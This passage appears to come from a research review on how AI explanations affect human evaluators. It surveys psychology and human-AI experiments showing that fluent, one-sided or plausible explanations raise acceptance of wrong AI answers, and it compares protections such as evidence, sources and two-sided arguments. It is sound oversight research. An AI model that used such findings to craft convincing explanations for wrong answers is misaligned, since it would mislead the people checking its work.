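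The experiment closest to an evaluator's task is in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). Participants read about well-established findings in psychology, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular. Some participants read versions that attributed the effect to brain circuitry, which added nothing to the logic.

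Adults without training in neuroscience rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying):

| Average rating | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good explanation** | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **Bad explanation** | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience barely affected how satisfying participants found the good explanations, but it made the bad ones mildly satisfying. Participants still rated the good explanations higher, but the gap shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students taking a neuroscience course were also susceptible. Experts were not, and they preferred the good explanations without the irrelevant neuroscience.

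This finding has held up better than the copying-machine result. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) replicated it in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when they contained irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested a related claim, that pictures of brains make an article more convincing. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, they reported little or no effect among about 2,000 people.

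Participants in these experiments rated explanations of true findings. Someone who finds a circular explanation satisfying may not accept a false claim because of it, although they could easily do so.

### Imagining that a claim is true

Koehler's (1991) review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, proposes that explaining why a claim would be true makes people find it more likely, even when the explanation is sound and they have learned nothing new. To explain the claim, they have to suppose for a moment that it is true. While they do, they see the problem in a way that fits the claim, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it.

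In one of the experiments behind this idea, *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* by Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why some later event, such as a suicide, might have happened. Some of them knew from the start that the event was invented. They still rated it as more likely than people who hadn't explained it. (The experiment also bears on belief perseverance, because other participants learned only afterwards that the event was invented.)

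If supposing that a claim is true makes people more confident in it, considering that it might be false should reduce their confidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were. When people first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better. Writing down a reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one.

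In all of these experiments, people produced the explanation themselves. An evaluator who reads an AI's explanation imagines less and may already have their own answer. The mechanism should therefore be strongest when someone sees the AI's answer before forming a view and then works out for themselves why it makes sense.

### One-sided evidence

An AI's explanation normally gives reasons for its answer and few or none against it. A reader could allow for this, as people do with a salesman. *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people make this allowance when they judge one-sided evidence.

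Participants read about legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. The police arrested the representative, and he sued for false arrest. Everyone read the same background facts. Some then read the argument of one side's lawyer, while others read both sides' arguments, and all predicted how a jury would vote. Those who had read only one argument leaned towards that side, although they knew that another side existed and could have guessed much of its case from the background. They were also more confident than participants who had read both arguments, and generally less accurate. The bias became smaller when the researchers drew attention to the missing side.

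The people with less information were more confident, probably because a single argument makes a more coherent story than two conflicting ones. An evaluator's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to whether they should accept an answer. A one-sided explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true, so checking each statement will not reveal the problem. Neither the drugstore lawyers' arguments nor the model's explanations in the disease test had to contain false statements to mislead.

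It is unusually easy to notice that something is missing in a legal case, since everyone knows that a trial has two sides. People who ask an AI a factual question may not think of its answer as one side of a case.

### How well people judge arguments

Mercier and Sperber (2011) are more optimistic about people's judgment. In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, they propose that reasoning evolved so that people could exchange arguments. Because speakers gain by persuading others and listeners by not being fooled, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

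Their evidence includes a logic puzzle called the selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In *Collaborative Reasoning* by Moshman and Geil (1998), only 9% of students who worked alone solved the puzzle, but 75% of small groups did. Groups do well partly because someone with the right answer can convince the others to abandon the more popular wrong answer during discussion.

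Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested laziness more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down arguments for their answers. Later they evaluated what they thought were other people's answers and arguments, but one of these was secretly their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They did so more often when it was wrong, which suggests some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

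Motivation also affects how much the quality of an argument matters. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had students listen to a proposal to make passing a major exam a requirement for graduation. If the exam might start the next year, strong arguments persuaded students much more than weak ones. If it would only start in ten years, after they had left, the quality of the arguments mattered less, and students were influenced mainly by whether the proposal came from an expert source. The copying-machine experiment may show the same pattern, since only a real reason seemed to help with a large favour.

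All this evidence is limited by the fact that people can check the right answer to the selection task once someone points it out. They may not be able to judge an argument about a subject they know little about. People also tend to be less critical of arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias.

### Where the predictions conflict

All five accounts predict that a good explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer. They differ on what a bad explanation does compared with no explanation, and on what would protect people from bad explanations.

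| Account | Effect of a bad explanation | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a reason | Raises acceptance about as much as a good one | Higher stakes |
| False sense of understanding | Raises acceptance if it sounds like a mechanism | Knowledge of the subject |
| Imagining the claim is true | Raises acceptance if the reader can picture the claim being true | Explaining why it might be false |
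| One-sided evidence | Raises acceptance if the argument is strong taken alone | Hearing the other side |
| Competent evaluation | Has no effect, or lowers acceptance | Motivation and the ability to check |

Several experiments with AI systems suggest that people can evaluate explanations competently, at least when the flaws are easy to see. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people in an image-classification task significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants answered questions about videos with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI most when its explanations were accurate and least when they were poor, with people who saw no explanations in between. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe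 and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

These results are evidence against the idea that any reason will persuade people, but they don't show that people used the explanations to find errors. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, the AI's answers were equally accurate in every group, and people who saw poor explanations rejected some of its correct answers too. They seem to have lost trust in the system as a whole.

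How much a bad explanation persuades people also depends on how visible its flaw is. Viewers can object when a picture highlights the wrong region, but an empty reason gives them nothing specific to object to. Irrelevant neuroscience can hide a circular argument that people would otherwise notice. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer is more like the neuroscience case, so evaluators would probably be less resistant to a fluent language model than experiments with visibly bad explanations suggest.

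Higher stakes should help against some mechanisms more than others. A person who is paying attention can see that "because I have to make copies" is no reason. But attention can't supply a fact that the explanation leaves out. Participants who read only one lawyer's argument were misled even though they knew it was one-sided. So showing evaluators the case against an answer may help them more than warning them to read carefully.

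The findings conflict most sharply over what happens when evaluators explain an AI's answer in their own words. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that evaluators would become less sure of themselves, while Koehler's account implies that they would become more sure of the answer. Explaining was harder in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments than in the other set, since most people can't describe the inside of a zip, but almost anyone can think of a reason why a troubled patient might have come to harm. An evaluator who tries and fails to reconstruct a model's reasoning may therefore start to doubt the answer, while one who easily thinks of an explanation for a wrong answer may become more confident in it.

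## Decision experiments with explained AI advice

Researchers have often tested whether explanations make people accept wrong answers from an AI, and the design rarely changes. Participants judge a series of cases, such as reviews to label as positive or negative, and a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) suggests an answer to each. Some participants also see an explanation. The wrong suggestions are either a real classifier's mistakes or errors the researchers planted.

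In early experiments with AI advice, explanations often improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone was still more accurate than people using its advice. In one experiment on predicting incomes, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Simply accepting the AI's advice more often could have raised people's scores, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They tested whether explanations helped people and the AI together outperform either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

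### Reviews and law-school questions

The experiment had three tasks. Participants labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as mostly positive or mostly negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four options. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition:

- **No AI.** Participants worked alone.
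- **Confidence.** They saw the AI's suggestion and how confident it was, as a percentage.
- **One explanation.** They also saw a reason for the suggested answer. On the reviews this was a highlight on the words that had most influenced the classifier, and on the LSAT it was a written argument of one or two sentences.
- **Two explanations.** They saw reasons for the AI's first and second choices.
- **Adaptive explanations.** They saw one explanation when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

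No software of the time could write good arguments for LSAT answers, so the researchers took arguments from a test-preparation book. The book had arguments only for the right answers, so the researchers wrote the ones for the wrong options themselves, in the same style. Participants who received a wrong suggestion on the LSAT therefore read an argument for it written by a competent person.

Participants had a financial reason not to copy the AI. They earned five cents for each review they labelled correctly and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by accepting every suggestion. They also learned after each answer whether they had been right.

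On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the suggestion. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the suggestion and confidence.

The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, a single explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each beer review has only two possible labels, so on that task both the correct and the false acceptance rate rose. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so a 2-point rise in correct acceptance would offset a rise of about 10 points in false acceptance. The paper reports significance tests for overall accuracy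 but not for these separate effects, so the evidence for them is weaker.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy for humans to spot, and that participants who saw a few of them learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

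Explanations could also add little, because the AI's confidence already predicted its mistakes well. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 it was least confident about and only 1 of the other 25. The adaptive explanations were meant to exploit this, and people did agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But their accuracy didn't improve, partly because 18 of those 25 low-confidence suggestions were right.

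Participants liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Few people seem to have used explanations to look for errors. The researchers coded several hundred comments, in which only 17 participants said they had used an explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

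### Mazes and the cost of checking

When people don't check explanations, it may be because checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort and benefits of three strategies: accepting the AI's answer, checking it, and solving the problem themselves. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

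A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer is worth R to the participant, and checking costs c in effort but always leads to the right answer. Accepting is then worth 0.8R on average and checking is worth R − c, so checking pays when

c < 0.2R

People should check more when the explanation lowers c or when a higher reward raises R. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both c and R in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits from a maze was the true one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a path drawn from the start to the suggested exit, and it crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

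The first experiment compared mazes of three sizes. On hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw a path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. They also chose the right exit more often, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions of every kind. On easy mazes (10 by 10), the path made no clear difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The researchers had also predicted that the path would lead people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on medium mazes, but the result was inconclusive.

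The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by giving some participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) that they had to trace themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the drawing, so the effort of using them must have caused the difference. The written directions also didn't raise acceptance, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

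In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and the colour change in effect marked the error for them. An AI able to mark its errors this way could instead avoid giving the wrong answer.

The other two experiments tested the benefit side of the theory and the theory as a whole. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the simplified model, checking is worthwhile if it costs up to 0.2 cents with the 1-cent bonus, or up to 10 cents with the 50-cent bonus. People were also willing to give up pay for an explanation. They gave up more for explanations of medium mazes than of easy ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions.

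### When an explanation makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the review and LSAT experiments, think explanations help only when they let people check the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation made this possible. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, including the reviews and the LSAT, and in those three it was also true when the AI gave no explanations.

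Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, and they had no separate measure of how checkable an explanation was. In two of the five successes, participants interacted with a model instead of reading a fixed explanation, so something other than checkability may have helped.

Their theory accounts for most of what happened in the two sets of experiments, provided that "checkable" means cheaper to check than to solve:

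| Task and explanation | Effort to solve alone | Effort to check with the explanation | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, highlighted words | Low (about 17 seconds) | About the same | More errors |
| Book reviews, highlighted words | Low (about 17 seconds) | About the same | Fewer errors |
| LSAT, written argument | Moderate (about a minute) | About the same | More errors |
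| Easy maze, drawn path | Low | Low | No clear change |
| Hard maze, drawn path | High | Low | Fewer errors |
| Hard maze, written directions | High | High | No clear change |

People who see highlights still have to do the original task of reading the whole text, as with the film review that the AI mislabelled. An argument for one LSAT option doesn't show that the other three are worse. Fok and Weld make a similar point about mazes. They predict that if people had to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit wouldn't help, but the shortest paths to all three would. The LSAT participants who saw arguments for two options did no better, but two arguments are much harder to compare than the lengths of two paths.

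The easy mazes show that a checkable explanation isn't enough if the problem takes little effort anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues had seen this in two earlier studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI highlighted its answer in the text, which should have made checking easy. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies early. Many participants had skimmed the passage for key words, even when it was five paragraphs long, so the highlights saved them little work.

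The effort of checking alone doesn't explain the book review results. The book reviews had the same kind of highlights as the beer reviews and took about as long to read, but the highlights had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong. How obvious the mistakes were, and whether participants learned from feedback, may matter as much as the effort of checking.

The two sets of experiments also differ in what they compared explanations with. In the maze experiments, people without an explanation saw only the AI's suggestion, while in the review experiments they also saw its confidence, which already pointed to most of its mistakes. Explanations would probably have looked more useful in the review experiments without the confidence scores.

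In the maze experiments, a wrong path always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error. Neither the LSAT arguments for wrong answers nor the model's explanation in the disease test had such a clear sign of error. The maze experiments are good evidence that people will check when checking is easy and reliable, because the researchers varied the effort required and kept the rest of the task the same. They provide little evidence about explanations that look fine when the answer is wrong.

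### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another way to get people to check is to change when and how they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed an idea from medicine called cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they decide so that they think instead of going with their first impression. For each photo of a meal, their 199 participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that had a similar flavour.

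A simulated AI chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photo and chose the one with the next most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. As in the disease test, the estimates could be correct and still support a wrong answer, because they were for replacing the wrong ingredient. A participant could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photo.

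Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. The forcing conditions made others answer first and then see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The three forcing methods didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
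| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong one | n/a | 64% | 48% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, people working alone were right about half the time, while people who saw the advice at once were almost never right. Forcing recovered less than half of this loss. It didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, and the averages imply that this was because it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. On those questions, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore made people less likely to accept the AI's choice in general, but the drop was larger when the AI was wrong (16 points against about 5).

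Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee finding the right one. When the AI was wrong, about a quarter of the choices in both groups were wrong ingredients other than the one the AI suggested. Fok and Weld make the same point with an imaginary AI that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone, and can always tell when the AI is right, would still be right only 55% of the time with its help.

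Users rated the system worse with forcing, but the difference was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. On a five-point scale, they rated it as more complex with forcing (2.95) than when the advice appeared immediately (2.64). They also gave it slightly lower marks for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose a design by its ratings could easily pick one that leads people to accept more errors.

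Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. This difference appeared in the full decision, which required both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, but the two groups gained about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove.

Everyone who got advice in this experiment also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed. In the cost-benefit model, forcing increases the effort of accepting the AI's answer, whereas a drawn path reduces the effort of checking it.

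### How people decide to reject advice

Acceptance rates don't show what goes through people's minds when they overrule an AI. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. They found three routes to rejection:

- **Intuition about the answer.** The person already has a strong view and the AI disagrees.
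- **Intuition about the features.** The explanation relies on something the person considers irrelevant, or gives it the wrong weight.
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** The person thinks that this is the kind of case an AI would get wrong.

When an explanation is plausible, people can't detect wrong advice from the features it cites, because they expect those features to matter. They can still compare the advice with their own view, but only if they have one, which may be why it helps to answer before seeing the advice.

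Participants saw two kinds of explanation. One showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction, and it increased overreliance. The other showed two similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With these examples, participants accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than they or the AI did alone.

Examples with true answers give people information that feature weights don't. If the AI got a similar case wrong, people have reason to doubt its answer on the current one, and the true answers help them judge the case themselves. In Guo and colleagues' framework, this is new information, which could improve even an ideal decision-maker's choices.

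The figures come from a small and unusual group in which nearly three-quarters of participants had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts with AI tools. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual, much as cognitive forcing does. Chen and colleagues cite a larger body of mixed results on examples, including an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were less effective than feature weights at helping people rely on the AI appropriately.

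### Results pooled across studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 100 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. People with AI help did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination brought gains when people were more accurate than the AI, and losses when the AI was more accurate.

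In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. They cover 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so neither average predicts much about a particular task.

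*AutoAnalysis* also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This result compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways, so it need not contradict the reviews and LSAT results, even though it seems to. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

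The paper reports no similar link between explanations and whether people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and AI alone, although far fewer experiments measured this. In the decision tasks, the AI was on average more accurate than the people, so the gain over people working alone could have come entirely from people accepting the AI's advice more often.

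## Fact-checking experiments with language model explanations

Bansal and colleagues had to write the arguments for wrong LSAT answers themselves. A language model can now produce a fluent argument for almost any answer in seconds. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on factual claims, where they know which claims are true and can give some participants evidence to read instead of an explanation.

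### Explanations or Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims as true or false. Other workers had written the 200 claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims, and each of five groups had 16 participants:

- **No help.** They saw only the claim.
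- **Passages.** They also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant.
- **Explanation.** They saw a short paragraph by GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages, saying whether the claim was true and why.
- **Passages and explanation.** They saw both.
- **Both sides.** They saw two paragraphs by the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

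The model was right about 78% of the claims. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Reading an explanation took about 1 minute per claim, and reading the passages took 2.5, so explanations look like the better tool until the claims are split by whether the model was right:

| | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d' | c |
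|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| **Passages** | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| **Explanation** | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| **Both sides** | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the group averages. They count any judgment that matches the model's verdict as an acceptance, even from people who never saw the verdict. By these estimates, explanations helped people tell the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones, though somewhat less than the passages did. Explanations also made people much more willing to accept the model's verdicts, and people who saw explanations accepted 65% of the wrong ones.

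Participants who saw explanations were 8 points more accurate than those who saw passages when the model was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations would therefore give higher overall accuracy only if the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Participants who saw both explanations and passages took as long as those who saw only passages, and were not significantly more accurate.

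The groups were small, and each person saw only about four wrong explanations. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the fall from 49% to 35% has a p-value of about 0.05 on a one-sided test and 0.10 on a two-sided test.

### Claims that are hard for everyone

Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 26 points when the model was right, from 61% without help to 87%, and lowered it by 14 points when the model was wrong, from 49% to 35%. The 52-point gap between 87% and 35% overstates the effect of a wrong explanation because the claims that the model got wrong were also harder for people without help.

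This problem affects any experiment that uses natural errors, because a model's mistakes aren't a random sample of questions. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 judged 80% of claims correctly when the passages contained all the evidence it needed, and 68% when they didn't. People who read the same incomplete passages had the same difficulty.

The difference can be much larger on harder questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with GPT-5-mini's on science problems, long texts, factual questions and conversations that might contain deception. The model was right 69% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 50% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that people working without help got about 60% of the questions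 the model answered correctly, but only 29% of the ones it got wrong. Without this baseline, researchers could wrongly attribute the 31-point gap to explanations.

An explanation also can't lower accuracy much on questions that people would have got wrong anyway. Xu and colleagues took 191 questions the model was unsure about and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38% overall. It rose by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The explanations did no visible harm, but seeing two candidate answers probably made people less inclined to accept the first.

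Researchers can also control for question difficulty by showing some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question. They then usually have to ask the model for the wrong answer instead of using an error it made on its own.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer to a question was correct, and then to explain why the wrong answer was correct. The 308 participants each answered eight two-option questions with the help of these responses, half of which were wrong. The responses included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

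| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 67% | 78% |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations led people to accept more of both. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

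Showing people sources instead of an explanation reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 5 points. On these averages, people would be more accurate with sources alone unless the model was right more than about 75% of the time. Adding sources to an explanation didn't reduce acceptance of right answers, but it prevented fewer errors than sources alone.

The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which isn't true of every AI system, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The participants who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still accepted the wrong answer.

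Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For example, the model answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People still accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so the gap may reflect other differences between the questions.

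Si and colleagues also found that people used contradictions to catch errors. When participants who saw only an explanation correctly rejected it, 41% of their comments mentioned a contradiction. In one case, the model labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. The same mistakes would be harder to catch in a model that contradicted itself less.

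### Evidence that people can read on the spot

If people rarely open links, designers can put the evidence next to the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to make plausible errors. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

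The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, at 86%, 83% and 81%. But the paper also reports how often each group accepted an answer, and the two acceptance rates follow from these figures:

| | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full article** | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| **Three paragraphs** | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| **Explanation** | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

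People who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was only slightly lower, at about 1.8 compared with 2.0, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept answers. This happened even though the model sometimes declined to defend the wrong answer and argued against it instead. The differences were largest for lists and summaries, which take more reading to check than a location does.

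In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and its level of certainty, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. All of them could open two evidence documents with a click. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. These differences could be due to chance.

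Evidence that is easy to open may therefore protect people from misleading explanations. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But explanations discouraged reading. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "more research", so they had less reason to accept a doubtful verdict than someone who needs an answer.

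In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of presenting evidence with different amounts of an AI's opinion. Online workers checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker that was right 88% of the time overall. The workers saw only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. On these, the majority verdict of unaided workers was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the fact-checker.

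Search results and quotations helped the workers without making them accept more of the AI's errors. Versions that added the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Total accuracy was 91% when the AI judged the sentences it was sure about and people judged the rest with evidence, compared with 88% for the AI alone. As workers gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions with more of the AI's opinion made their judgments worse.

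The quotations may have helped because they gave the workers new information. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving scores on this measure required information from outside the model.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing people a case for and against each claim is another way to stop them from accepting the model's verdict uncritically. It resembles a one-round debate, except that a single model writes both arguments. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides agreed with 44% of the model's wrong verdicts, compared with 65% for people who saw an ordinary explanation. But they also agreed with fewer of its right verdicts (73%, compared with 87%). The two groups were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, as measured by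 d', so the second argument seems only to have made people more sceptical.

One reason is that the model could produce a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument in favour repeated that he was third. In 42% of the comments, people said they had gone with whichever argument seemed stronger. In another 27%, they had noticed that both arguments led to the same answer, a useful sign that the model couldn't produce a case for the other side.

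A later experiment had a better result, but the evidence is weak. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
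|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 61% | 53% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

In both experiments, people accepted fewer answers, right and wrong, when they saw arguments for both sides than when they saw a one-sided explanation. This finding is more reliable than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their groups had only 25 people each, and accuracy was 60% with two-sided explanations and 58% with one-sided ones.

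### Wrong verdicts and uncertain ones

A language model's fact check can also be inconclusive. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied this case using 40 political headlines, half of them true. They recruited 2,159 Americans and asked some whether they believed the headlines and others whether they would share them. Some participants saw only the headlines, and others also saw ChatGPT's fact checks.

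ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Berger and colleagues reused the data and counted "unsure" as wrong, which gives the model an accuracy of 52%. It helps to count unsure replies separately from wrong verdicts because they affect readers differently.

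On average, ChatGPT's replies didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed shrank by 4.5 points, which could be chance. DeVerna and colleagues then compared people with and without the replies on the same headlines, which takes care of item difficulty, and found two kinds of harm:

- **Wrong verdicts.** Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points.
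- **Uncertainty.** Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

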